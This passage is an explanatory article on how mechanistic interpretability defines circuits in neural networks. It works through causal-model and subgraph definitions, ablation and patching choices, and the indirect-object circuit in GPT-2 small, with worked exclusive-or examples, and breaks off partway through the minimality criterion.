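# Formal definitions of circuits in neural networks

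## Neural networks as graphs of computations

In research on artificial neural networks, a circuit is a graph of small computations that accounts for what a network does on some set of inputs. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks to explain their outputs. Researchers in this field have described circuits for narrow tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence or adding two numbers. They have not agreed on one definition, so whether a graph counts as a circuit may depend on the definition used.

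A neural network is a function built from many simple steps. A typical step multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the network's input. The values that the steps produce are called activations, and they change with the network's input.

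A very small network can serve as an example. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function called exclusive or. The network can be drawn as a graph with a node for each of x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂ and y, and an arrow, or edge, from one node to another wherever the first value is used directly to calculate the second. The graph has six edges, four from the inputs to h₁ and h₂ and two from h₁ and h₂ to y. A node's parents are the nodes with edges into it, and its node function calculates its value from theirs. No path of edges leads from a node back to itself, because no step can depend on its own result. Such a graph is called directed and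 acyclic, and one that records a network's steps is the network's computational graph.

Researchers choose how much computation each node in the graph represents. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that one can draw any network as a single node or give every neuron its own node, which produces about a billion nodes. For language models, most researchers use a level of detail between these two.

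### The graph of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An MLP block is a small network of weighted sums and nonlinear functions that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the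 model assigns to it as the next token.

For the graph, the most important feature of these components is that each one adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers say that components "read from" the stream and "write to" it.

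Take a model with two heads, a and b, in its first layer and a head c in its second, and leave out the MLP blocks. If the embeddings are x₀, then c receives

x₀ + a(x₀) + b(x₀).

A change in any of the three terms can change what c computes, so c has three parents: the input, a and b. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that wherever the model computes f(a + b), the graph has an edge from a to f and another from b to f. Since the stream at any layer is the sum of everything before it, every component has an edge from every component in earlier layers. In a plain layered network, by contrast, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so edges connect only adjacent layers.

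The resulting graph is dense. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use widely, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. With one node per head, one per MLP block, and one each for input and output, the graph has 158 nodes. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and do not feed each other, but they do feed that layer's MLP block. This gives 11,611 edges. Each head uses the stream in three ways. Two determine how much each position counts, and the third provides the content the head moves. Counting these separately gives 32,491 edges, which is the total implied by the percentages Chen and colleagues report.

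Each head can be treated as a node, even though programmers usually implement a layer's heads together, stacking their results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can cut this matrix into blocks, one for each head, and that the layer's output then equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but the stacked version runs faster.

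The same algebra gives a way to follow influence along single paths. In a model with only the first-layer heads a and b, and a final matrix U that produces the logits,

U(x₀ + a(x₀) + b(x₀)) = Ux₀ + Ua(x₀) + Ub(x₀).

Each term on the right corresponds to one route through the graph from tokens to logits. The route for Ux₀ skips the heads, so this term can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". For components in different layers, Elhage and colleagues multiply the earlier component's output matrix by the later component's input matrix and call the product "virtual weights". These weights measure how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one wrote. They can be close to zero, because heads work in small subspaces of the stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap. An edge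 in the full graph therefore marks a possible influence, which may be negligible.

These equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that most transformers apply to the stream before each component. Including it doesn't change the edges, because each component still receives the whole sum. But the input splits into separate terms only if the scale is held fixed, and the scale depends on everything in the stream.

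### Switching parts off

Ablation tests how a node or edge affects a network's output. A researcher replaces its value with zero or another stand-in, runs the rest of the computation, and checks the output. In the small network above, holding h₂ at zero changes the last of the four outputs from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three unchanged. If the stand-in comes from a run on another input, the test is called patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes patching as three runs: one on the original prompt, one on a prompt without the relevant information, and one in which a component's value from one of these runs replaces its value in the other.

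### Where the word comes from

Computer scientists used the term "circuit" long before anyone looked for circuits in trained networks. A Boolean circuit is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes, called gates, each compute AND, OR or NOT on their input bits. The circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂), for example, computes exclusive or. In an arithmetic circuit, the gates add and multiply numbers. A circuit in this sense contains every gate needed to compute its function, so an entire neural network is a circuit whose gates compute weighted sums and nonlinear functions.

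In interpretability, "circuit" came to mean part of a network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), which studied the image classifier InceptionV1, defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of the network, made up of some of its nodes and the connections between them. The nodes are features, meaning neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to some property of the image, and the edges carry the network's own weights. For example, one neuron responds to cars, and its weights make it respond more strongly to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. Other neurons respond to curves at particular angles. To test their account of these curve detectors, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand to implement the algorithm they thought they had found, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

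Their glossary allowed edges only between adjacent layers. This suits a network in which each layer feeds only the next, but not a transformer, where the residual stream links components many layers apart. Later definitions have dropped the restriction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's directed acyclic computational graph. The nodes may be components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, or features, and the edges represent information flow between them. The survey also distinguishes task-level circuits, which are meant to cover a whole capability that researchers represent by a dataset of examples, from query-level circuits, which cover the model's response to one prompt.

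### Finding a circuit and explaining it

Sun and Toneva describe mechanistic interpretability as a two-stage process in which researchers identify a minimal part of the computational graph that drives the behaviour, then attach an algorithm to it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this order "where-then-what" and illustrate the goal with a network that recognises rectangles. Finding the circuit means locating the parts involved, while explaining it means establishing that some detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last one checks whether there are four right angles. Researchers can also work in the opposite order, "what-then-where", by proposing an algorithm and then searching the network for a place that implements it.

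The best-known circuit in transformers illustrates what each stage produces. Given a sequence like A B C A B, many language models predict C. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of attention heads. A head in the first layer writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. When the model reaches the second B, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses that information to find the position of C and raises the logit of C. The circuit consists of these two heads, the input, the output and the edges among them. The explanation is a rule that a person can follow, which is to find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it.

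The first stage is worthwhile because a small part of a large graph can often perform a task on its own. In indirect object identification, a standard test, a model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Chen and colleagues found a subgraph of GPT-2 with 1,158 edges, or 3.56 percent of the total, that still ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence when they set all the other edges to zero. Such a subgraph leaves far less to explain than the whole model does, but it is still much more complicated than a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

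### Why an informal definition is not enough

Olah and colleagues described the state of their field in 2020 by quoting the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." The small exclusive-or network shows the problem. If we remove h₂ and keep x₁, x₂, h₁, y and the edges between them, we need a definition of a circuit to decide whether what remains is a circuit for exclusive or.

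Under Méloux and colleagues' definition, the graph without h₂ is a circuit because it has at least one path from input to output. They treat how well a circuit matches the network as a separate question, and this one gives the wrong output on one input in four. Sun and Toneva define a circuit by its variables, functions and order of computation, and require its output to equal the network's on every input in the task. The graph fails that requirement unless the task leaves out the input 1, 1. Makou and colleagues ask that a circuit recover "a substantial fraction" of the model's performance, and three right answers in four may or may not be substantial. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) report in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the usual target is at least 80 percent, which the graph would miss if scored by its share of right answers. All of this assumes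 that removing h₂ means setting it to zero. If h₂ is instead replaced with its average value of ¼, the graph no longer gives the exact output on any input.

In real models, choices like these can determine whether the same list of edges is judged a faithful circuit or a failure. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for a copying task from five models and scored each circuit twice, once with only the edges that the search had selected and once with every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one selected edge. They say the second method is closer to common practice. It raised accuracy by between 22 and 85 percentage points.

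The behaviour itself is not always well defined either. Rai and colleagues note that tasks in circuit research have no formal specification and are represented by a dataset of examples instead, so two datasets for "addition" may require different circuits. Circuit sizes are also hard to compare. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, explains that one circuit may consist of entire layers and another of single neurons, and that some researchers select nodes while others select edges. The claim that one circuit is smaller than another has no definite meaning until researchers agree on what to count.

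## A circuit as variables, functions and an order

Sun and Toneva define a circuit as a causal model and require it to match the network's output on every input in the task. A causal model consists of variables and a rule for calculating each variable from others, so one can work out what would happen if a variable had a different value. Their definition adapts one that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Causal Abstraction* as part of a common language for interpretability methods.

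### The four parts of a causal model

A causal model with m components is a quadruple (V, U, F, ≻):

- V is a list of m hidden variables, v₁ to v_m, which hold the intermediate results of the computation and its output.
- U is the input variable.
- F is a list of m functions, f₁ to f_m, one for each hidden variable.
- ≻ is a partial order on the hidden variables. If v ≻ w, then v is upstream of w, and the calculation of w may use v.

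Each hidden variable gets its value from the equation

v_k = f_k(Pa(v_k), U),

where Pa(v_k) stands for the parents of v_k, all of which must be upstream of it. The order is partial because two variables may be unrelated, in which case neither can use the other. It must also be strict, meaning that no variable is upstream of itself.

The exclusive-or network from the previous section can serve as an example again. From here on, h stands for the whole model, so the two intermediate values get the new names v₁ and v₂. With ReLU (rectified linear unit) as the usual name for the function max(0, ·), the model is

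h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

One way to write it as a quadruple is

V = (v₁, v₂, v_out)

U = (x₁, x₂)

F = (f₁, f₂, f_out), where f₁(U) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), f₂(U) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and f_out(v₁, v₂) = v₁ − 2v₂

v₁ ≻ v_out and v₂ ≻ v_out.

Here m is 3, because the output counts as a hidden variable. The order does not relate v₁ and v₂, since neither uses the other.

The quadruple has no separate list of edges because the parents determine them. An edge runs from each parent to its child, and from U to every variable whose function uses the input. The example has four edges: from U to v₁ and v₂, and from v₁ and v₂ to v_out. The earlier drawing of the same network had six because x₁ and x₂ were separate nodes. Sun and Toneva treat the input as a single variable, which for a language model is the whole text.

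The order also follows from the functions, and Geiger and colleagues leave both the graph and the order out of their definition. Their causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one function per variable. Formally, each function takes the values of all the variables, including its own. A variable Y is a parent of X if, for some setting of the other variables, changing Y alone changes the result of X's function. This test covers all possible values, not only those that come up in practice. In the example, v₂ is a parent of v_out even on a set of inputs where v₂ is always 0, because setting v₂ to 1 would change v_out. When Y is a parent of X, Geiger and colleagues write Y ≺ X, whereas Sun and Toneva would write Y ≻ X.

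Causal models can also represent the algorithms that researchers propose as explanations of a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses an almost identical definition for this, with input, inner and output nodes and the same equation for each node. A detailed circuit and a simple algorithm are then the same type of object, and a map between their variables, called an alignment, can relate them.

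### The four conditions for a circuit

Sun and Toneva's full definition is in an appendix. A causal model with m components is an m-circuit of a model h on a task S if it meets four conditions:

1. The input variable U takes its values in S.
2. Every hidden variable is real-valued. More exactly, v_k is a list of n_k real numbers.
3. One hidden variable, v_out, is terminal, which means that no variable is downstream of it. Its value is a list of d real numbers, the same length as the output of h.
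4. For every s in S, the value of v_out on input s equals h(s).

The first condition limits the claim to the task. A circuit on S is also a circuit on any subset of S, but it may fail on a larger set.

Under the second condition, a variable may hold a single neuron's activation or a long vector, such as the output of an attention head. Its value can't be a symbol like "noun" or "true" unless it is encoded as a number. Sun and Toneva drop this restriction for interpretations, the simpler models meant for people to read.

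The third condition identifies which variable to compare with the network. For a language model, d is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, since h returns one logit per token.

The fourth condition requires every logit to match exactly on every text in S, so a single mismatch disqualifies the causal model. Chen and colleagues' small subgraph of GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, but correct rankings are not enough to satisfy this condition. The definition has no measure of partial success and does not weight inputs by probability.

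The paper's main text gives a shorter version of the definition that also requires a path from U to v_out. This requirement matters only in unusual cases. If h gives the same output on all of S, a circuit can consist of a single constant function, and whether it has a path from U depends on whether an unused argument counts as an edge.

For exclusive or, let S contain the four pairs of binary inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). For these inputs, in this order, v₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and v₂ is 0, 0, 0 and 1, as in the earlier table for this network. This makes v_out 0, 1, 1 and 0, the same as h, so the fourth condition holds. The variables are all real numbers and nothing is downstream of v_out, so the causal model is a 3-circuit of h on S.

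Removing (1, 1) from the task leaves three inputs, which we call S′. On these inputs v₂ is 0, and v_out equals v₁. A causal model with the single variable v₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is also its output, gives 0, 1 and 1, as h does. It is a 1-circuit of h on S′. The ReLU is unnecessary here because x₁ + x₂ is never negative on these inputs. The network is the same as before, but its second neuron is no longer needed to account for the output. Exclusive or and ordinary OR differ only on (1, 1), so a circuit on S′ does not show which of them the network computes.

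### Why every variable has exactly one value

The fourth condition refers to "the value" of v_out on an input, which makes sense only if there is exactly one. A system of equations can have no solution, as with v = v + 1, or infinitely many, as with the pair v₁ = v₂ and v₂ = v₁. In both examples, a variable depends on itself, directly or through another variable. Some such loops are useful, and Geiger and colleagues allow them in their general definition. They represent bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, as a cyclic model in which any sorted list is a solution. An acyclic model, which has no loops, always has exactly one solution.

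We can prove this by induction. For a fixed input u, we list the hidden variables so that each comes after everything upstream of it. Such a list, called a topological order, always exists because a finite model without loops has some variable with nothing upstream. We put that variable first, remove it from the model, and repeat with the rest.

The first variable in the list has no parents, so its function depends only on u and returns one value. If the first k − 1 variables each have exactly one possible value, then so does the next, because its parents are all among them and its function has fixed arguments. By induction, every variable has exactly one possible value given u, so there is exactly one solution, which Sun and Toneva write as V^F(u).

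*Circuit Pedantry* (Blass and Gurevich, 2019) proves the same result for Boolean circuits, but attaches the values to edges instead of nodes. It then shows that every way of carrying out the computation gives the same output, provided that each gate acts before any gate it has a path to. Gates with no path between them may act in either order or at the same time. The paper is mainly concerned with quantum circuits, where entanglement makes this harder to prove than for Boolean circuits, for which it may seem obvious.

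In the example, we can calculate v₁ and v₂ in either order. The 12 attention heads in one layer of GPT-2 small do not feed each other, so a computer could run them one at a time in any of 12!, or 479,001,600, sequences and get the same results. The definition therefore needs only a partial order. Albarghouthi (2021) makes the same point in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, using a distinction from the study of compilers. A neural network is a data-flow graph, which records what data each node needs, rather than a control-flow graph, which prescribes the order of operations.

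The order also keeps the model well defined after an intervention. Sun and Toneva define an intervention on v_k, such as patching, as replacing f_k with another function, possibly with different parents. The new parents must still be upstream of v_k, so the altered model has no loops and the same induction applies to it.

### The order of a node's arguments

The evaluation order ensures that a node's parents are computed before the node, but it doesn't specify which parent is which argument of the node's function. This matters for subtraction, though not for addition. If we swap the two arguments of f_out in the example, the output becomes v₂ − 2v₁, which is 0, −2, −2 and −3 on the four inputs. Only the first of these is correct, even though the graph and the evaluation order haven't changed.

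Sun and Toneva's equation passes the parents to f_k without stating which value fills which place. Geiger and colleagues have a convention that fills this gap. They label each value with the name of its variable, so that no two variables ever share a value, and a set of values always shows where each one came from. Definitions that start from a graph need some other device:

- Albarghouthi fixes a total order on the edges, and a node's function takes its arguments in that order.
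- Blass and Gurevich match each gate's incoming edges one to one with the places in its function. They also allow several edges between the same two nodes, so a gate that multiplies two numbers can receive the same number twice.
- Kratsios and Zimmermann (2026), in *A Computationally-Efficient Closed-Form $C^{s,1}$-Extension Formula*, label the nodes with whole numbers, and a gate takes its parents in increasing order of label.

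Kratsios and Zimmermann, who use circuits to measure how much computation it takes to fit smooth functions to data, point out that the labels need not match the order of evaluation. Suppose a division gate has parents labelled 2 and 7, and node 2 uses node 7. Node 7 must be evaluated first, but node 2 is still the numerator because its label is smaller.

Division raises a further problem, since it may have no result at all. Take a causal model with

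a = (x₁ − x₂)²

b = x₁ + x₂

v_out = a / b.

On (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the circuit gives 1, 1 and 0, which matches exclusive or. On (0, 0) it divides by zero. With the arguments swapped, b / a is defined only on (0, 1) and (1, 0). Kratsios and Zimmermann handle this by building a circuit's domain gate by gate, removing every input that would give some gate an argument outside that gate's domain. They say a circuit "computes f on Ω" if Ω lies inside the circuit's domain and the circuit's output equals f(x) for every x in Ω.

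Replacing Ω with S and f with h turns the second half of that definition into Sun and Toneva's fourth condition. The first half is an extra safeguard, which circuits don't need if all their functions accept any real numbers. By this standard, a / b computes exclusive or on three of the four inputs. Kratsios and Zimmermann's example is 1/(1/x), which equals x everywhere except at 0, where it is undefined.

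### What the definition permits

The simplest circuit for any model has one hidden variable, v_out = h(U). All four conditions hold whatever h and S are. Sun and Toneva call this the trivial causal model. It puts the entire network into a single function, so it doesn't explain how the network works. Because this circuit always exists, saying that a model has a circuit on some task is uninformative, and any information has to come from the circuit's particular variables and functions.

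The number m is not informative either, because we can always add variables that do nothing. Adding v₃ = 1 to the exclusive-or circuit, with no outgoing edges, turns the 3-circuit into a 4-circuit. Similarly, adding m − 1 constants to the trivial circuit gives an m-circuit of any model for every m ≥ 1.

Other definitions rule out this kind of padding. Albarghouthi requires every node to lie on a path from an input to an output. Kratsios and Zimmermann allow only one node without children, which must be the output. Since every path in a finite acyclic graph can be extended to a node without children, every node then leads to the output.

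Such rules exclude disconnected nodes, but they do not exclude useless ones. Suppose we add v₃ = x₁ and v₄ = −x₁ to the original circuit and change the output to

v_out = v₁ − 2v₂ + v₃ + v₄.

Both new variables lie on paths from the input to the output, and changing either one alone would change the result. But they cancel each other out on every input. Excluding them requires a minimality condition, which Sun and Toneva deliberately leave out.

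Limiting the functions that nodes may compute also makes a circuit more informative. Kratsios and Zimmermann choose gates from a fixed list that includes addition, multiplication, division, exponentials and logarithms, and no gate has more than two inputs. A one-node circuit for h then exists only if h itself is on the list, and the number of gates measures how much work the computation takes. Sun and Toneva place no limit on F, so they can describe a transformer at any level of detail, but their definition also allows the trivial circuit.

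A circuit made of simple gates may still be only a list of answers. In *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) study how to turn circuits into neural networks by replacing each gate with a small network. They prove that for any function on the finite set of numbers a digital computer can represent, some ReLU network reproduces it exactly. Their construction reserves a separate part of the network for each possible input and stores the answer there, so the network's size grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Read as a circuit, this network would satisfy the fourth condition perfectly but show only which output goes with which input. Kratsios and colleagues therefore distinguish an algorithm from the function it computes, since many algorithms can compute the same function.

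Sun and Toneva also note that a circuit remains a circuit after a change of basis, which means describing the same vector with different coordinates. In the example, we can combine v₁ and v₂ into one hidden variable with two coordinates, z = (v₁, v₂), so that v_out = z₁ − 2z₂. Now replace z with

w = (v₁ − v₂, v₂)

and change the output function to v_out = w₁ − w₂. The output is the same, because (v₁ − v₂) − v₂ = v₁ − 2v₂. On the four inputs, w₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1, 1 and w₂ takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1. The first coordinate is now OR and the second is AND, and the circuit subtracts one from the other.

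In the original coordinates, a natural description is that v₁ counts how many inputs are 1 and v₂ corrects the result when both are. In the new coordinates, the circuit checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Both descriptions are accurate for the same arithmetic, and the four conditions give no reason to prefer either.

### The missing link to the network's activations

Neither hidden neuron in the exclusive-or network ever computes OR. The value appears only after we combine the two neurons' activations, and the definition still accepts it as a coordinate of a hidden variable. Circuits can depart much further from the network. Consider

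c = x₁ − x₂

v_out = c².

On the four inputs, the output is 0, 1, 1 and 0. This is a 2-circuit of h on S, although the network does not subtract one input from the other or square anything.

It satisfies the definition because the four conditions depend on h only through its outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on S therefore have the same circuits on S, however different their weights are.

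One of Sun and Toneva's own experiments shows why this is awkward. They built transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six designs sort the list and then check it, while the other two look for duplicates by counting. If a sorting transformer and a counting transformer gave identical outputs on every list, a circuit that described the sorting would also be a circuit of the counting transformer. The experiment was meant to distinguish the two approaches, but the definition of a circuit does not do so by itself.

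The fourth condition also covers only ordinary runs, without interventions. In the circuit with v₁ and v₂, setting v₂ to zero correctly predicts what happens when a researcher switches off the network's second neuron, while setting c to zero in the other circuit doesn't correspond to any possible change to a single neuron. A causal model always specifies the effect of an intervention, but the definition doesn't require the network to respond in the same way.

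Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and Toneva describe circuits more narrowly. In their glossary, they define a circuit as a "subset of the model's computational graph" that can reproduce the model's behaviour on its own. In their review of related work, they describe it as a choice of edges from that graph, with each edge marked 1 if it belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. In their experiment on indirect object identification, the circuits are sets of attention heads in GPT-2 and in Pythia, another family of language models. They switch off the other heads by replacing each head's output with the one it produces on a sentence with the two names swapped. All of these descriptions would exclude c = x₁ − x₂ from a circuit for the exclusive-or network.

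The broad definition is useful for the theory, which compares models with different architectures and needs to describe them at different levels of detail. But a circuit needs a further condition to explain one particular network. One option is to require that every hidden variable equal the activation of a named component on every input in S, and that the variable's function be the one the component computes. The original v₁ and v₂ satisfy this condition, but c does not.

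The stronger condition requires a circuit to use the network's own functions, so we have to decide what to put in place of the parts left out. On the smaller task S′, we could drop v₂ because v₁ alone gave the right answers. But the network's own output function is v₁ − 2v₂, which needs a value for v₂. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this decision part of the set-up. It defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's graph, and the circuit's output is what the network computes when everything outside the subgraph is held at stand-in values, such as zeros or averages.

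## A circuit as part of the network, and what replaces the rest

The subgraph definition starts from the network's own computational graph, G, and keeps part of it. In the notation of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, f_G is the function that the whole network computes, a circuit C is a subgraph of G (written C ⊆ G), and the complement C̄ is everything in G outside C. To run the circuit on an input x, a researcher fixes the activations in the complement at a list of values α and lets the nodes in C compute as usual. The result is

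f_C(x | C̄ = α),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Every node in C keeps its function and weights from the network, but the definition also requires a choice of α. The same subgraph computes different functions under different choices of α, so a claim about a circuit depends on both C and α.

The definition does not require f_C to match f_G, and researchers measure the match separately, as faithfulness. If the match is exact on every input in the task, the kept nodes and the fixed values together form a causal model that meets Sun and Toneva's four conditions. If C is the whole graph, nothing is replaced and the match is perfect, so a high faithfulness score is informative only when the circuit leaves out much of the graph.

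### Three replacements for one neuron

The exclusive-or network outputs 0, 1 and 1 on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which make up the smaller task S′. If we remove v₂ and keep everything else, the circuit computes v₁ − 2α, where α is the value that replaces v₂ and v₁ is 0, 1 and 1 on these inputs.

| Replacement for v₂ | α | Outputs on S′ | Error on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
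| Mean over all four inputs | ¼ | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value on (1, 1) | 1 | −2, −1, −1 | 2 |

Replacing v₂ with 0 causes no error here because v₂ is already 0 on all three inputs. The mean is ¼ only because it includes (1, 1), where v₂ is 1. The mean over S′ alone is 0, so it also causes no error.

Zero has no special status, however. We could rewrite the network so that its second neuron outputs v₂ + 5 and the output node subtracts the 5. The function is the same, but setting the second neuron to zero now gives an error of 10. The other two replacements still give errors of 0.5 and 2, because their values also increase by 5.

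Whether zero or the mean is the better replacement also depends on how we measure error. On all four inputs, including (1, 1), zero gives errors of 0, 0, 0 and 2, while the mean gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Zero has the smaller average error (0.5 against 0.75), but the mean has the smaller average squared error (0.75 against 1).

### Zeros, averages and values from other inputs

Replacing a node's output with zero causes the same problem in language models. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that later nodes may rely on a node's average output as a constant, like the 5 in the example. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and used averages instead. Averaging over a set of reference sentences keeps only what the node's outputs on them have in common. If a head always outputs some name, its average output no longer identifies a particular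 name, but it may still make a name more likely than a verb. However, the result depends on the reference sentences, and the average may be a value the node never takes, such as ¼ for v₂, which is always 0 or 1 on binary inputs.

Resampling ablation avoids impossible values for single nodes by copying the activations from a run on another input, often called the donor. The circuit's output then depends on the donor as well as the original input, and researchers usually average its score over many pairs. But the copied activations carry information about the donor. With (1, 1) as the donor, v₂ has the value it takes when both inputs are 1, while v₁ has the value it takes when at most one is, a combination that no ordinary run of the network produces.

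Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that setting components to zero is the strictest test, because a zeroed component transmits nothing, whereas a patched one may still carry traces of the original input. They compared the vectors on GPT-2 small's edges before and after replacement, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. On the indirect object identification task, the similarity was 0.943 for averages and 0.996 for values from a closely matched prompt, but only 0.597 for values from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that supposedly removed edges may still transmit much of what the task requires. The figures alone do not establish this, because two prompts that differ only in a name should give similar activations, and the small difference between them may contain everything that matters for the answer.

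The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights came from a compiler instead of training. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The averaging head uses one of its incoming edges only for the tokens' positions, which are the same for every text. The circuit can leave this edge out under resampling, which replaces the positions with identical ones, but needs it under zero ablation, which removes them.

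Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a task requires fixing the ablation as well as the set of prompts. In the indirect-object task, they recommend ablating with zeros if researchers want the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that the next word is a name, and with averages if they take that decision as given. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* requires a match for every α that a whole region of inputs can produce, so it does not depend on one α. A later section covers this guarantee.

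### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

A researcher also has to decide whether to replace whole nodes or single edges. The small transformer from the first section has heads a and b in its first layer and head c in its second. Its graph has nine edges: four from the input (to a, b, c and the output), two each from a and b (to c and the output), and one from c to the output. Suppose a search selects three of these edges: the input to a, a to c, and c to the output.

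An edge-level circuit keeps exactly these three edges and replaces the other six. With a tilde for replacement values, head c receives

x̃₀ + a(x₀) + b̃,

and the output node receives c's real result together with replacements for everything else.

A source-level circuit keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected outgoing edge. Here those nodes are the input, a and c, so only b's two edges carry replacement values. Head c now receives x₀ + a(x₀) + b̃, and the real values of the input and a also reach the output directly. This keeps many more of the network's real signals, which helps explain why Makou and colleagues' circuits scored higher this way even though the search had selected the same edges.

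A node-level circuit lists the nodes to keep and replaces every other node's output everywhere it is used. Keeping the input, a, c and the output gives the same result as the source-level circuit, because replacing a node is the same as replacing all its outgoing edges.

Researchers can divide the graph further. Some keep a head only at certain positions in the text and replace its output elsewhere. Others treat each path from input to output as a separate unit, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so this approach is often intractable, according to Miller and colleagues. They list six choices that specify an ablation: the size of the units, whether to replace nodes, edges or paths, the replacement values, the token positions, whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it, and whether to start from the original prompt or the altered one. They found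 that no two of the seven well-known studies they compared had made the same six choices.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known application of the subgraph definition is Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They used 15 templates to generate sentences like the earlier example, in which "John" appears twice and the correct completion is "Mary". They then measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

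Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They patched one head at a time along its direct paths to the output to see which heads changed the logit difference, then looked for earlier heads that influenced those. They found 26 heads at particular positions, or 1.1 percent of all head-position pairs. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. A few negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

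Wang and colleagues used mean ablation on the attention heads outside the circuit and kept every MLP block. They took the averages over sentences that follow the same templates as the originals but contain three unrelated names. One name occurs twice in every original sentence, so averaging over those would preserve the fact that a name repeats, which the task depends on. The 26 heads in the circuit could not do the task alone, because the model fails if all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed.

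They proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated. Faithfulness requires

|F(G) − F(C)|

to be small. For the 26 heads it was 0.46, or 13 percent of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still omit parts the network is able to use. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured how much this compensation distorts tests that remove one group at a time. Patching the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and patching the backups 0.74, which makes the backups look more important. When they also held later components at their original values to stop them compensating,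 the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect such omissions. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C \ K) − F(G \ K)|

should be small, where the backslash means "without". In other words, the circuit and the network should respond alike to the same damage. Suppose a network has two identical routes to the answer and the circuit contains only one. Taking K to be that route leaves the circuit with nothing, while the network still answers correctly by the other.

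Testing every subset was impractical, since even 26 items have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when Wang and colleagues built K one node at a time to maximize the difference, the difference reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. The circuit is therefore far from complete by this test, and they could not readily interpret the subsets that gave the large differences.

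The third criterion, minimality, requires that for every node v in C there is some subset K of the other nodes for which

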